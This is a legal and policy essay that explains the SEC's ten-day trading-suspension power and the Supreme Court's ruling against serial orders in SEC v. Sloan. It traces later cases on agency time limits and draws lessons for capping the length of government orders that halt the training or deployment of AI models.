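# Time limits on emergency halt orders: SEC v. Sloan and the drafting of AI halts

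## Summary orders and the SEC's ten-day power

A summary order is an official order that takes effect before the affected party has had a hearing. Health inspectors issue them to close contaminated kitchens, and aviation authorities issue them to ground aircraft. Legislatures that grant such powers often set a duration cap, which is the longest an order can stay in force. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock markets, can stop trading in a company's shares without warning, but only for ten business days. Lawmakers now have to decide what limit, if any, to put on a newer kind of summary order, one that stops a company from training or running an artificial intelligence (AI) model and may have to last for months.

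The SEC's suspension of trading in QMMM Holdings, a Hong Kong digital marketing company listed on Nasdaq, is typical of how it uses its power. For a year after the company went public, its share price stayed between $1 and $4. The price then jumped to $207 and fell to $71 within a week, according to *What Foreign Issuers Should Know About SEC Trading Suspensions* (2026), a client note by the law firm Cooley. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Foreign Firm Suspension Blitz Spurs Monthslong Trading Halts* (2026) reports that the surge followed social media posts promoting the shares after QMMM announced a cryptocurrency strategy. The SEC issued its order on Friday, September 26, 2025, and trading stopped at 4:00 a.m. the following Monday.

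The SEC's *Order of Suspension of Trading* (2025) is barely a page long. The commissioners cited "potential manipulation" of QMMM's stock by "unknown persons" who had recommended it on social media, apparently to inflate its price and trading volume. They did not accuse QMMM itself of anything. They set the suspension to end at 11:59 PM on October 10.

Legislatures grant powers like this because serious harm can occur before a hearing can be held. Someone who bought QMMM at $207 had lost about two-thirds of the money within the week, long before a judge could have reviewed the case. Advance notice can also do harm. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on trading suspensions explains that staff prepare them in secret to keep any related investigation effective, and to protect the company and its shareholders in case the commissioners decide not to act. Court orders are slower and narrower. When the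 SEC defended its power before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Sloan* (1978), it argued that injunctions take time and evidence to obtain and that courts will issue them only against wrongdoers. In QMMM's case, the agency did not know who the wrongdoers were.

### What Section 12(k)(1)(A) allows

The power comes from Section 12(k)(1)(A) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The current text is in Title 15 of the U.S. Code.

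The Commission can suspend trading in a single stock without a court's permission or any other official's agreement, although it must consult the Commodity Futures Trading Commission if the order involves a security futures product.

The SEC may suspend trading when "in its opinion" the public interest and the protection of investors require it. Congress did not require proof of a violation or even an emergency, a term it defined only for the agency's separate market-wide powers in Section 12(k)(2). SEC staff say the reasons for suspensions include overdue company reports, doubts about the accuracy of press releases, suspicious trading by insiders, possible manipulation, and trouble clearing and settling trades.

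A summary order suspends trading in "any security" outside an exempted class. Exchange members, brokers and dealers may neither carry out a transaction in the security nor induce anyone to buy or sell it. The company itself can continue to do business. The SEC had suspended trading in 14 Asia-based companies by late April 2026, and many of them stated in public filings that their operations had not materially changed, as Cooley noted.

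Finally, the suspension may last "for a period not exceeding 10 business days." The provision does not mention extending or repeating an order, and in *Sloan* the Court refused to read that omission as permission for the SEC to issue one order after another on the same facts.

A suspended company can challenge the order in court, but review is limited. Under Section 12(k)(5) of the Securities Exchange Act, a federal appeals court may consider only the information the Commission had when it issued the order. The court cannot stay the order unless it finds, after notice and a hearing before a panel, that the agency acted arbitrarily, abused its discretion or otherwise broke the law. The short length of suspensions is a bigger obstacle. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that even two consecutive suspensions would last no more than 20 days, too short for effective review while they were in force.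 Officials also do not fully agree on how a company can get to court. Law360's *SEC's Peirce Says Trade Suspension Appeals Belong In Court* describes a case in which the SEC refused to terminate a COVID-era suspension of a penny stock. Commissioner Hester Peirce concurred, but wrote separately that suspended companies can appeal to a federal appeals court without going through the agency first.

The SEC still uses this power regularly. It recently suspended trading in TJGC Group, according to *SEC Suspends Trading in TJGC Group Limited* (2026), a news item from October.

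### From "ten days" to "10 business days"

Congress first granted the power in 1934, in Section 19(a)(4) of the original Act. It covered stocks traded on national exchanges. The same paragraph let the SEC close an entire exchange for up to ninety days with the President's approval. A document that the SEC (1940) prepared for its session of May 20, 1940, recites that part of the law. The test it sets out has the same two elements as today's, the protection of investors and the public interest.

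The 1934 provision did not cover stocks that dealers traded among themselves, "over the counter." In 1964 Congress added a matching power for these stocks in Section 15(c)(5). In 1975 it merged the two provisions into a new Section 12(k), which kept the cap of "ten days." The U.S. Supreme Court regarded these as changes in coverage and arrangement, and described the older provisions as substantially identical to the new one for its purposes.

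The 1975 law also strengthened a slower power, in Section 12(j). The SEC could already suspend a security's registration for up to twelve months if the company had broken the securities laws, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. From 1975, such a suspension also stopped brokers and dealers from trading the security. The Senate committee that reported the bill wrote that it expected the SEC to use this power, rather than the ten-day one, "in cases of extended duration."

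Congress lengthened the limit from ten days to ten business days in 1990, twelve years after *Sloan*. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, Public Law 101-432 of October 16, 1990, rewrote all of Section 12(k), and the notes reproduce the earlier text with its limit of "ten days." Congress changed other parts of the subsection in 2000, 2004 and 2010, but the notes for those years record no change to this limit.

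The thirty-seven consecutive orders in *Sloan* ran from April 29, 1975, to May 2, 1976, which is 370 days counting both ends, or ten calendar days for each order. Counted that way, QMMM's suspension would have ended on Wednesday, October 8, after eight trading days. It was counted in business days and ended on Friday, October 10. Two trading days matter little to a stock, but a drafter who writes "thirty days" or "ninety days" into a new statute should still specify calendar or business days.

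### The case for a cap, and the case against

In Section 12 of the Act, Congress gave the SEC several suspension powers, and their limits vary with the breadth of the order and whether anyone gets a hearing first.

| Provision | What stops | Hearing first? | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12(k)(1)(A) | Trading in a particular security | No | 10 business days |
| 12(k)(1)(B) | All trading, on an exchange or elsewhere | No, but the President must notify the SEC that he does not disapprove | 90 calendar days |
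| 12(j) | A security's registration, and with it trading through brokers and dealers | Yes | 12 months, or permanently if the SEC revokes the registration |
| 12(f)(2) | An exchange's right to trade a security without listing it | No | No cap; lasts until the SEC approves an application to reinstate the right |

The usual argument for capping the length of a summary order is that the agency issues it on untested facts, before the people who could correct a mistake have had a chance to speak. The U.S. Supreme Court called the ability to suspend trading, even for ten days, without notice, a hearing or findings on a record "an awesome power" because of the harm it can do to a company, its shareholders and other investors.

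People who did nothing wrong suffer much of that damage. The SEC staff acknowledge that a suspension often causes a dramatic fall in the share price, and that shares may be worthless if no market for them remains. Cooley points out that companies in QMMM's position may be victims of the manipulation, yet they face reputational harm, official inquiries and lawsuits. Shareholders of two of the 14 suspended companies have already sued. Cooley advises companies, so it has an interest in stressing their side, but the SEC's own orders partly support its point, because most of them attribute the suspected scheme to unknown persons.

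A cap also pushes the agency to pursue other remedies, which it could put off indefinitely without a deadline. The U.S. Supreme Court understood the ten days as time for the SEC to prepare those remedies, such as a restraining order, an injunction, or the suspension or revocation of the stock's registration. Justice William Brennan noted in his separate opinion that the SEC had used its summary power to keep trading in one security suspended for 13 years. A court can seldom rule on so short an order before it expires, so the cap provides much of the protection that judicial review would otherwise give the company.

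The objection to a short cap is that the danger may outlast it. Justice Harry Blackmun, who agreed with the result in *Sloan* but not all of the reasoning, gave the example of an agency that cannot adequately inform the public about a suspected manipulation within a single ten-day period. He also thought the slower remedy in Section 12(j) left gaps, because it does not help when someone other than the company broke the law, when the security is not registered, or before the agency can hold a hearing and make a formal finding. Nearly fifty years later, QMMM falls into the first of those gaps.

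The majority replied that the SEC could publish its reasons at the end of the ten days and let investors judge for themselves, and that the agency should ask Congress for the power to suspend trading longer if it needed it. The first reply is fairly convincing for stocks, since a buyer who has read about a suspected fraud can decline to buy. Publication helps existing shareholders less, but a longer suspension would not help them either.

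The number ten proves very little by itself. The U.S. Supreme Court inferred that Congress had weighed the public interest against the burden on private parties and concluded that ten days was enough to gather the necessary evidence, but the Court cited no study of how long investigations take. The figure is a legislative judgment about stock trading, and nobody should apply it to another field without asking how long the work there would take.

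Section 12(f)(2), in the last row of the table, is an exception. Congress allowed a summary suspension with no cap on its length, but limited the power in other ways. The SEC can act only within 60 days after the exchange begins trading the security on this basis, and the order affects only that exchange's right to trade it. The exchange can apply to have its right restored, and the SEC must offer a hearing before it grants the application. But the exchange has to start that process itself, and the provision sets no deadline for the SEC's answer. Congress also barred review of the suspension under the Act's ordinary appeal provision.

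### What an AI halt would stop

An AI halt is an order to stop or restrict the training, internal use or deployment of an AI model. Training is the long computation that gives a model its abilities. Internal use is the developer's use of the model for its own purposes, such as writing software or conducting research, whether or not outsiders also have access. Deployment is making the model available to customers or the public. An order could cover any one of these alone. The developer could still run the model on its own computers if the order covered only deployment, and customers could still use the existing version if it covered only training. A drafter therefore has to decide which activities the order covers before a limit on its length can have a clear effect.

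A day of an AI halt also harms the affected party more than a day of a trading suspension. A company can still serve its customers while trading in its stock is suspended, but a halt on a developer's main model could stop the business itself. This is a reason to set a short time limit on AI halts.

The public may need the halt to last much longer than ten business days. Investigators would have to establish what the model can do, why it behaved as it did, and whether a proposed fix works. If the halt expires first, the company may lawfully resume before they have finished. The Supreme Court's fallback, in which the agency publishes its reasons and lets people judge for themselves, would help little here. An investor can refuse to buy a suspicious stock, but the people a dangerous model might harm may never have chosen to use it and may have no way to avoid it.

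Leaving out the cap creates the opposite danger. An official who has only a preliminary suspicion can order a company to stop work, and the agency then has no deadline for proving its case or lifting the order. The order can then become a permanent ban without a hearing. The AI bills put before Congress in 2026, like any statute that authorizes AI halts, have to address both dangers. They must allow enough time for a real investigation and ensure that an order issued without a hearing cannot last indefinitely without one.

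## SEC v. Sloan and the thirty-seven consecutive orders

Canadian Javelin, Ltd. was a Canadian company whose common stock traded on the American Stock Exchange and on several exchanges in Canada. On November 29, 1973, the SEC suspended trading in the stock for ten days because the SEC found that the company had issued false and misleading press releases. When the ten days ran out, the SEC issued another order, and it kept renewing the suspension this way for more than a year. These were serial orders, meaning consecutive orders that an agency issues to keep a restriction in place beyond the time limit on each order.

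According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Samuel H. Sloan v. Securities & Exchange Commission* (1975), the suspension lasted through January 26, 1975, and trading resumed the next day. That is 424 days, which would have taken at least 43 orders. The U.S. Supreme Court later said trading resumed on January 26, which would make the suspension 423 days long, but that day was a Sunday.

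The market stayed open for 92 days. On April 29, 1975, the SEC suspended trading again because the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had begun an extensive investigation into alleged manipulation of the stock. The SEC issued 37 orders back to back, and the last one expired on May 2, 1976, after 370 days. In all, the SEC kept the stock off the American market for 794 of the 886 days from the start of its first suspension to the end of its last.

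### Samuel Sloan's thirteen shares

Samuel Sloan was a New York securities dealer who did business as Samuel H. Sloan & Co. He owned 13 shares of Canadian Javelin and had also sold the stock short, meaning he had sold shares he did not own in the hope of buying them later at a lower price. The suspensions prevented him from completing those trades.

Sloan was an awkward advocate for shareholders. A federal court had ordered him to stop breaking the SEC's rules on record keeping and capital. On April 28, 1975, the day before the 37 orders began, the SEC revoked his registration as a dealer and barred him from working with any other dealer. He argued his own case all the way to the Supreme Court.

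Sloan first sued in a district court in 1974 and lost. He then asked the Second Circuit to review the orders directly. The judges rejected most of his "blunderbuss attack" as frivolous, but they took seriously his claim that the SEC could not issue consecutive ten-day orders indefinitely. Apparently no court had considered the question. The judges had almost no record to base a decision on, and Sloan's papers covered only the suspension that had ended in January. But during the argument, the SEC offered him "some sort of administrative hearing," which no statute required. On October 15, 1975, the court dismissed his case and left him free to return after that hearing.

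Sloan petitioned for the hearing at once. The SEC rejected his petition because he had not sworn to it or drafted it properly. He filed a sworn version on March 11, 1976, and the SEC rejected it on April 21. He went back to the Second Circuit on April 23, and the suspension ended on May 2. Sloan later told the Supreme Court that the SEC had timed its refusal to coincide with its last order, so that it could call the case moot before any judge heard it.

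This time Sloan won on the main issue. In *Sloan v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1976), Judge Robert Anderson of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit found enough evidence of probable manipulation to justify the order of April 29, 1975, but he rejected the practice of extending it. Congress had authorized suspensions "for a period not exceeding ten days," and no statute expressly allowed the SEC to add one period to another. The court directed the agency to stop using successive orders to suspend trading in a security for more than ten days.

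### Why the case was not moot

Federal courts decide only live disputes, and no order against Canadian Javelin was in force when the Second Circuit ruled. Sloan relied on an exception for disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review." The exception applies only when the challenged action ends too soon for anyone to litigate it fully and there is a reasonable expectation that the same person will face it again.

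The SEC did not dispute that suspension orders expire before courts can finish reviewing them, but it disputed that Sloan was likely to face more of them. It said investors now knew the facts about Canadian Javelin, so there was no reason to think it would have to suspend that stock again. It conceded that Sloan might own some other stock that it would suspend, but argued that nobody could work out the odds without knowing how many stocks he held. Sloan's count had changed during the case from about 400 securities to 150. He said the SEC had issued consecutive suspensions for 12 of the 150.

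The U.S. Supreme Court did not need the calculation, because Canadian Javelin was likely to attract another series of orders and Sloan apparently still owned its shares. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the company had "a history of sailing close to the wind," and six SEC staff reports recorded that the agency or the exchanges regarded it as a "chronic violator." Sloan's other holdings further raised the probability that a suspension would affect him again. He also argued that the SEC had counted suspended shares against his firm's capital and then barred him for having too little of it, but the Court found it unnecessary to consider this.

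The exception helped Sloan because the company he had invested in had such a bad record. A business that receives one summary order, with nothing in its past to suggest another, would have more trouble meeting the repetition condition. A legislature that wants courts to review short orders should not assume that the exception will always keep a case from becoming moot.

### How the majority read the cap

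All nine Justices ruled against the SEC on May 15, 1978, and Rehnquist wrote for six of them. He framed the question in the way most favorable to the agency, assuming that it had reconsidered every ten days whether the public interest still required a suspension. He concluded that even then the SEC could not issue a series of orders based on a single set of circumstances, and he gave four reasons.

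Rehnquist began with the words of the cap. The SEC read "for a period not exceeding ten days" as a limit on each order, so that it could issue as many orders as it found necessary. He allowed that this was "perhaps not an impossible reading," but he did not think it the natural one. On its face, he wrote, the phrase sets the longest time for which the SEC can suspend trading for any single set of circumstances. On that reading, the SEC could not prolong a suspension by issuing new orders over the same events.

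Congress had clearly authorized the SEC to suspend trading for ten days. Because the power was so drastic, the Court expected an equally clear mandate before it would let the agency extend a suspension "virtually without limit," and it found none in Section 12(k).

Neighboring provisions supported the same conclusion, because whenever Congress had authorized a longer measure against a person, company or security, it had required notice and an opportunity to be heard. Section 12(j) did so for suspensions of up to twelve months, as did another provision that let the SEC suspend a broker's registration for the same length of time. The closest comparison was an older provision that let the SEC postpone a new broker's registration for 15 days on its own authority, but continue the postponement only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Congress evidently knew how to write a short summary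 measure with an extension. Section 12(k) contained only the short measure, and Rehnquist would not treat the lack of an extension provision as permission to extend without any hearing.

Finally, he relied on the purpose of the ten-day period, which was to give the SEC time to prepare its other remedies. The agency has to do more to use those remedies than to issue a summary order, so it would have much less reason to use them if it could renew a summary order whenever it liked.

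These reasons support what can be called the same-circumstances rule, under which one set of events justifies only one capped period unless the statute clearly says otherwise. The word "circumstances" does not appear in Section 12(k), and the Court inferred the rule from the cap, the severity of the power and the rest of the Act. How strongly the rule applies in another field therefore depends partly on whether the statute there has a similar structure.

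### The SEC's four arguments

The SEC began its defense with a hypothetical. Suppose it discovers a manipulative scheme and suspends trading for ten days, then thirty days later discovers an unrelated scheme in the same stock. The SEC argued that it could surely suspend trading again. If so, it could also act on a new scheme discovered on the tenth day, which would produce two consecutive orders, so consecutive orders must be lawful at least sometimes. Congress had told the agency to consider the public interest and the protection of investors, and had not limited it to new schemes. On this reading, an old scheme that still threatened investors on the eleventh day met the statutory test as well as a new one would.

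Rehnquist replied that the conclusion did not follow, because the power to respond to a new event does not include the power to act again when nothing new has happened. His logic is correct, but the majority needed its other reasons to show that Congress allowed further orders only in response to new events.

The SEC's lawyer also claimed that the 37 orders had three separate grounds: market manipulation, a change in the company's management, and an overdue annual report. In footnote 7, the Court doubted that the SEC regularly suspended trading because a company changed its managers. It reasoned that the change at Canadian Javelin was suspicious only because of the alleged manipulation, so it could hardly count as an independent ground. Even if all three grounds were independent and each supported an order, the other 34 orders would have no independent ground.

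The dates were worse for the SEC than the footnote suggests. On the second day of oral argument, according to the transcript (U.S. Supreme Court, *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Samuel H. Sloan*, 1978), Sloan told the Justices that the directors replaced the management on March 6, 1976, and that the annual report became overdue on March 31. The SEC had issued 32 orders before the first date and 34 before the second. When a Justice raised this, the SEC's lawyer agreed that manipulation was the ground for the orders during most of the period.

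The SEC next argued that Congress's purpose was to keep markets fair and orderly, and that the agency's other powers could not always achieve this. An injunction was slow to obtain, and it could stop a manipulator from trading but not everyone else from trading at a manipulated price. Section 12(j) did not help because the SEC did not claim that Canadian Javelin itself had carried out the manipulation. Without serial orders, the agency would have to stand by from when it first suspected a scheme until it could prove who was responsible.

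The majority described the complaint about delay as a familiar one from agencies that would rather not face an opponent in a hearing. It pointed out that the SEC had gone to court for an injunction against Canadian Javelin and some of its principals when it began the 1973 suspensions, and had approved another suit, against the management, during the 37 orders. The SEC could also have published its reasons after ten days. The Court's main answer was that even if the agency sometimes had no satisfactory remedy, the Justices would not read the section more broadly than its language and the statutory scheme reasonably allowed.

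The SEC's third argument was that it had read the statute this way since 1944, and that courts owe great deference to an agency's consistent interpretation of its own statute. Rehnquist accepted the general principle but found no sign that the SEC had ever examined its legal authority in any detail when it issued consecutive orders. The weight a court gives an agency's reading of a statute depends on the quality of the agency's reasoning, and here there was none. He added that even a long-standing, well-explained practice could not have overcome the clear indications in the statute.

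The best of the SEC's four arguments was that Congress had known about its repeated suspensions and accepted them. In 1963 the SEC told a House subcommittee in writing that it issued more than one suspension when it found, after ten days, that another was necessary. A Senate committee described the same practice in its report on the bill and wrote that it "accepts this interpretation." The following year Congress re-enacted the power and extended it to stocks traded over the counter. The SEC's lawyer told the Court that the agency had also described its practice in annual reports since 1946 and that an oversight committee had approved it in 1959.

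The Court answered that the SEC had not mentioned this interpretation to the Congress that created the power in 1934, and that the agency's statement came 29 years later, when legislators were considering a different question. The Justices were unwilling to presume that Congress as a whole knew of the practice from "a few isolated statements in the thousands of pages of legislative documents." Even if Congress had known, they said, re-enacting the old words would not have changed their plain meaning. They also noted that in 1975 the same Senate committee, by then renamed, had pointed the SEC to Section 12(j) for long suspensions.

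In 1963 the committee had addressed the exact question before the Court and agreed with the SEC. The majority gave that statement little weight and used the committee's own 1975 report to discount it further. The result still makes sense, because six Justices thought the text was clear and a committee cannot amend a statute. But a reader who found the cap ambiguous could reasonably have sided more with the SEC.

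### Harvey Pitt and the search for a limit

Harvey Pitt, the SEC's general counsel, argued that the agency had been issuing consecutive orders for 33 years, each "only after making a separate and fresh review" of the facts. The Justices wanted to know where the practice would end.

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript of the first day of argument, a justice asked whether there was any limit on the number of times the SEC could use its ten-day power consecutively. Pitt said there was, because the agency could not abuse its discretion and a court could order it to end a suspension if it did. Asked about 36 orders in a row, he said he thought the facts of this case did not necessarily suggest an abuse, but he conceded that a court might find one. He said the SEC would not have appealed if the Second Circuit had ruled against it on that ground, but he did not believe the number of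 orders alone could ever settle the matter. A complicated manipulation might take 180 days to prove, he said, and judges could ask whether the investigation was moving diligently. He would not accept 30, 40 or 50 days as a fixed standard.

This diligence test would have been hard to apply to the SEC, though it has some appeal because investigations vary. Each order expired before a court could review it, and the agency seldom explained its decisions. Pitt also admitted that the staff could recommend another ten days without anything new. They might report only that they were still arranging to take testimony in Newfoundland.

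One Justice then asked what would happen if the staff said it would take six months to put the case together. Would the commissioners "just have rubber stamps for six months"? Pitt said no, and that such an estimate would be the strongest argument for publishing what they knew and ending the suspension as soon as possible. Yet under the system he was defending, the SEC had kept a suspension going for more than a year by deciding ten days at a time, so it never had to ask whether a halt of that length was justified.

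The list of orders printed for the Court had 36 entries. Sloan pointed out that a clerical error had dropped the order of December 25, 1975, the twenty-fifth in the series of ten-day orders that began on April 29. A Justice asked whether the commissioners had all been in their offices that Christmas Day. Pitt said yes, then corrected himself and said they had probably voted three or four days earlier. He explained that at least three of the five commissioners had to approve each order and that the agency recorded their votes in its minutes. The record contained none of those minutes. The earliest staff memorandum in the record was dated May 2, 1975, three days after the suspension it recommended had begun. Pitt said that in an emergency the staff often briefed the commissioners orally.

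This shows how little an outsider could learn about whether the commissioners had considered the orders, though it doesn't prove that they hadn't. Near the end, a Justice remarked that a lawyer who gets a temporary injunction is the hardest man to find afterward, and asked why the SEC would behave any differently. Pitt insisted that the agency did not claim a power to renew suspensions forever, and a Justice replied, "Only 370 days."

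### Brennan and Blackmun

Justice William Brennan, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, agreed with the holding but thought the majority had been too gentle. He pointed to the suspension that had lasted 13 years. Pitt said that the company had been in bankruptcy and that court-appointed officers had asked the SEC to keep trading closed while they reorganized it. He added that the agency would not do this again. Brennan called the 13-year suspension an extreme example but noted that the record was full of suspensions lasting most of a year.

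Brennan's main complaint was the SEC's failure to explain its orders. When the SEC suspended trading in Canadian Javelin, its public notice said only that the public interest and the protection of investors required it. It repeated this formula in every notice except the one that followed Sloan's sworn petition. Sloan eventually obtained some staff memoranda through a Freedom of Information Act request, but the SEC had removed the staff's recommendations from them. When the SEC finally agreed to consider his objections, it required him to state under oath why its conclusions were wrong, without telling him what they were, which Brennan called "obscurantism run riot."

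Brennan also saw a practical weakness in the majority's rule. It lets the SEC issue a new order for a new emergency, so someone has to be able to tell whether the emergency is new. He feared that the holding would "have no force" unless the agency stated its reasons each time. He was right that the same-circumstances rule depends on disclosure. The SEC's one-page order against QMMM in 2025 would have met at least part of his objection, because it described the suspected manipulation and a court could have compared it with a second order.

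Justice Harry Blackmun thought the majority read the cap too strictly. In his view, it no longer had its full literal force, because the Senate committee had accepted successive orders and Congress had known about them when it enacted the 1964 amendments. The 1975 report called for more caution, but he did not think it entirely abolished the power to issue them. He would have let the SEC use successive orders with restraint in a real emergency, even if nothing new had happened since the first.

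The SEC lost Blackmun's vote because it had shown no restraint. He noted that it had issued all but the last of its orders without emergency findings. For more than a year shareholders could not sell their stock, and the only reason they were given was an "opaque suggestion" that the agency was waiting for news of regulatory action in Canada. They had no chance to dispute the facts until April 22, 1976, ten days before the suspensions ended. Like Pitt, Blackmun would have judges look for an abuse of discretion, but he specified that during a long suspension the agency had to explain the emergency and offer an opportunity for an interim hearing.

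### What the Court left undecided

*Sloan* decided only what Congress had authorized in one section of one Act. Sloan had also argued that a suspension without notice or a hearing violated his constitutional right to due process. The Second Circuit avoided that claim because it had already found the orders unlawful under the statute, and the Supreme Court did not take it up. Only Justices Brennan and Marshall addressed it, and they thought that even a one-year suspension without notice or a hearing obviously violated the fundamentals of due process. If Congress had expressly allowed the SEC to renew its orders without limit, *Sloan* would not have barred the renewals, but a shareholder could still have challenged them on due process grounds.

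The majority did not decide whether the SEC may immediately issue a second order for a different emergency. It noted that the case did not involve one, and assumed for the sake of argument that the agency had the power. Brennan confirmed that the question was open. Footnote 7 suggests that a court might ask whether the new fact would have justified a suspension by itself. That test is easy to apply to an unrelated fraud, but harder when investigators learn that the original scheme was larger than they had thought or that another person had joined it. The Court called the Canadian Javelin affair "a single, though likely sizable, manipulative scheme," which implies that discovering more of the same scheme does not allow a new suspension period.

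The decision also leaves some doubt about orders with a gap between them. A Justice asked Sloan whether the SEC could suspend a stock in January and again in March for the same reason, and Sloan said that it could. He said that it would be unlawful for one order to expire on January 12 and another to begin on the morning of January 13, but he struggled to explain the difference except by appealing to what Congress had intended. The Court's reasoning is stricter than Sloan's answer, because it treats ten days as the maximum for any single set of circumstances, whether or not the days are consecutive. Its holding is narrower and concerns a series of orders that continues a suspension past the initial ten days. An agency that waited a week before repeating its order could still try to argue that it had complied. A drafter can prevent this argument by applying the limit to the total number of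 days under all orders that arise from the same events.

The Justices were clearest that only Congress can lengthen a cap, however great the agency's need. If the SEC needed longer suspensions, Rehnquist wrote, "the proper source of that power is Congress." The same reasoning would be a problem for an official who ordered a 90-day AI halt under a statute that did not mention extensions. If the investigation was unfinished on day 90, the developer could cite *Sloan* against a second order based on the same model and the same danger. The official might still win if the rest of the statute showed that Congress expected longer halts, but relying on that would be risky.

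### Later cases and the end of deference

In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court cited *Sloan* in a footnote for the general principle that courts have the final word on what a statute means and must reject an agency's reading that contradicts Congress's clear intent.

Courts have continued to strike down improvised extensions of statutory time limits. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) long used "tolling orders" to give itself more time under the Natural Gas Act, although no statute expressly authorized them. The Congressional Research Service's *For Whom the FERC Tolls* (2020) describes the practice as widely used and generally accepted until the federal appeals court in Washington rejected it that year. The Supreme Court had likewise rejected a long-standing agency practice in *Sloan*.

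A more recent case follows the argument in *Sloan* closely. When a district has no U.S. Attorney, its chief federal prosecutor, federal law allows the Attorney General to appoint an interim one for 120 days. If that appointment expires, the district court may choose someone to serve until the vacancy is filled. The Attorney General appointed Erik Siebert in eastern Virginia on January 21, 2025, and when his 120 days ended in May, the district's judges kept him in office. He resigned in September, and the Attorney General then appointed Lindsey Halligan under the same 120-day power. Halligan obtained an indictment of Letitia James, the attorney general of New York.

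In *United States v. James* (2025), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, the government argued that nothing in the statute prevented the Attorney General from making several interim appointments during one vacancy. The SEC had similarly argued that its ten-day cap applied to each order and did not limit the number of orders. The judge disagreed and held that the Attorney General had 120 days in total. Otherwise, the judge reasoned, the executive could avoid Senate confirmation indefinitely by "stacking successive 120-day appointments," and the district court's power to appoint might never take effect. The government also claimed that Congress had approved the practice when it re-enacted the limit in 2007. The judge replied that a handful of repeat appointments under two presidents hardly amounted to a longstanding practice.

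The judge did not cite *Sloan* in the analysis of the statute, whose text supports a limit more strongly than Section 12(k) does because it names the institution that takes over when the 120 days run out. The penalty was also more severe, as the judge dismissed the indictment because Halligan had no authority to seek it. The Justice Department appealed on December 19, 2025, according to *United States v. Comey; United States v. James* by States United, a legal group that represents former officials supporting the other side. The ruling is useful evidence of how a judge today reads a time limit that doesn't mention renewal, but it comes from a single trial court.

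The law has shifted in favor of challengers since 1978. Under *Chevron*, courts had to accept an agency's permissible reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read it differently themselves. That gave agencies an argument the SEC had lacked. Rehnquist had conceded that the SEC's reading was not quite impossible, and a lawyer defending serial orders under another statute could have argued that a possible reading of an unclear time limit was a permissible one. The U.S. Supreme Court removed that argument in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which requires judges to use their own judgment to find the best reading of a statute and bars them from deferring to an agency simply because the words are ambiguous.

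*Loper Bright* matters little for Section 12(k) itself, because the Court had already interpreted the section independently and found its meaning clear enough to reject the agency's view. It matters more for newer statutes, where no court has yet decided whether a cap limits each order or the whole restriction. In their legal commentary *How 2nd Circ. Gave Loper Bright Real Force In SEC Cases* (2026), Renshaw, Hacker and Keating regard the Second Circuit's recent decisions as an early and significant indication of how the ruling may affect SEC litigation.

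An agency's interpretation can still carry some weight. Under *Loper Bright*, it deserves particular respect if the agency adopted it at about the time Congress passed the statute and has kept to it since. The SEC would have met only the second condition, because its practice began ten years after the 1934 Act. In *James* the test worked against the government. Three days after Congress enacted the 120-day limit in 1986, Samuel Alito, then a Justice Department lawyer, had advised that the Attorney General could not make a second appointment after the first expired. An agency that receives a new summary power would be wise to publish its view of the time limit early, although a court could still reject it.

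After *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give an agency discretion over how long an order lasts. If the best reading of a statute is that Congress delegated that choice, judges must respect the delegation, within constitutional limits, and check that the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly. To authorize extensions, a legislature must therefore write the statute clearly enough that a judge would find that authority without deferring to the agency's interpretation.

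## What happens when the ten days run out

Under *Sloan*, the SEC cannot renew a suspension over the same events, but the stock may still not trade normally once the suspension ends. Other rules then apply, some of them only because the SEC issued an order, and they can leave a company's shares without a working market for months. A duration cap does not limit these later effects, so anyone drafting one has to account for them.

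### Rule 15c2-11 and over-the-counter stocks

Over-the-counter stocks don't trade on an exchange, so investors rely on brokers' published quotations, the prices at which brokers will buy or sell, to find a price and someone to trade with. SEC Rule 15c2-11 controls when a broker may start or resume quoting a stock. According to the SEC's *Publication or Submission of Quotations Without Specified Information* (2026), a proposal to narrow the rule, the agency adopted it in 1971 to prevent fraud in the shares of shell companies and other thinly traded businesses. The proposal would limit the rule to equity securities, so it would still cover stocks.

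A broker can skip the review that the rule requires by relying on the "piggyback exception." This covers a stock that already has quotations, as long as no more than four business days in a row have passed without one. A ten-day suspension breaks that chain. A broker who wants to quote the stock afterward has to start again:

1. The broker gathers information about the company, such as its line of business, the shares it has issued, and its latest balance sheet and profit and loss statement. The information must be current and publicly available.
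2. The broker reviews it and must have a reasonable basis for believing that it is accurate and comes from a reliable source.
3. The broker certifies this on Form 211 and files the form with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers.
4. Once FINRA has processed the form, the broker can publish quotations.

A qualified quotation system, an electronic market where brokers post their prices, can instead do the review and publish the result for brokers to rely on.

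Under amendments the SEC adopted in 2020, brokers cannot use the piggyback exception for a suspended stock until 60 calendar days after the suspension order expires, according to the agency's *Supporting Statement*. If one broker completes the review during that time, the others cannot rely on that review to quote the stock. If no broker has completed the review by the end of the 60 days, the exception remains unavailable because it requires recent quotations.

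The waiting period is fixed, but the review of Form 211 has no deadline, and the company cannot file the form itself. It can publish better accounts and hope a broker takes an interest. The SEC's investor bulletin advises shareholders to ask brokers whether they intend to quote the stock again. In the meantime, an investor can ask a broker to buy or sell the shares, provided the broker did not solicit or recommend the trade. The SEC warns that this can be very risky without reliable information about the company.

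### The SEC's answer to Apotheca

The SEC's *In the Matter of Apotheca Biosciences Inc* (2020) discusses the harm a suspension can do. Apotheca was a Florida company that promoted hemp-based health products. On June 28, 2019, the SEC suspended trading in its stock through July 15, citing doubts about the company's press releases and about cold calls to investors. In one release, Apotheca had said it planned to move its stock to a higher tier of the over-the-counter market within weeks. Its application failed in January 2019, but it did not tell investors until after the suspension.

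Apotheca petitioned the SEC on July 9 to end the suspension. It called the order a "kill-switch" that had caused "irreversible damage," and said two planned acquisitions had collapsed because of it. The SEC rejected the petition on December 22, 2020, more than 17 months after the suspension expired.

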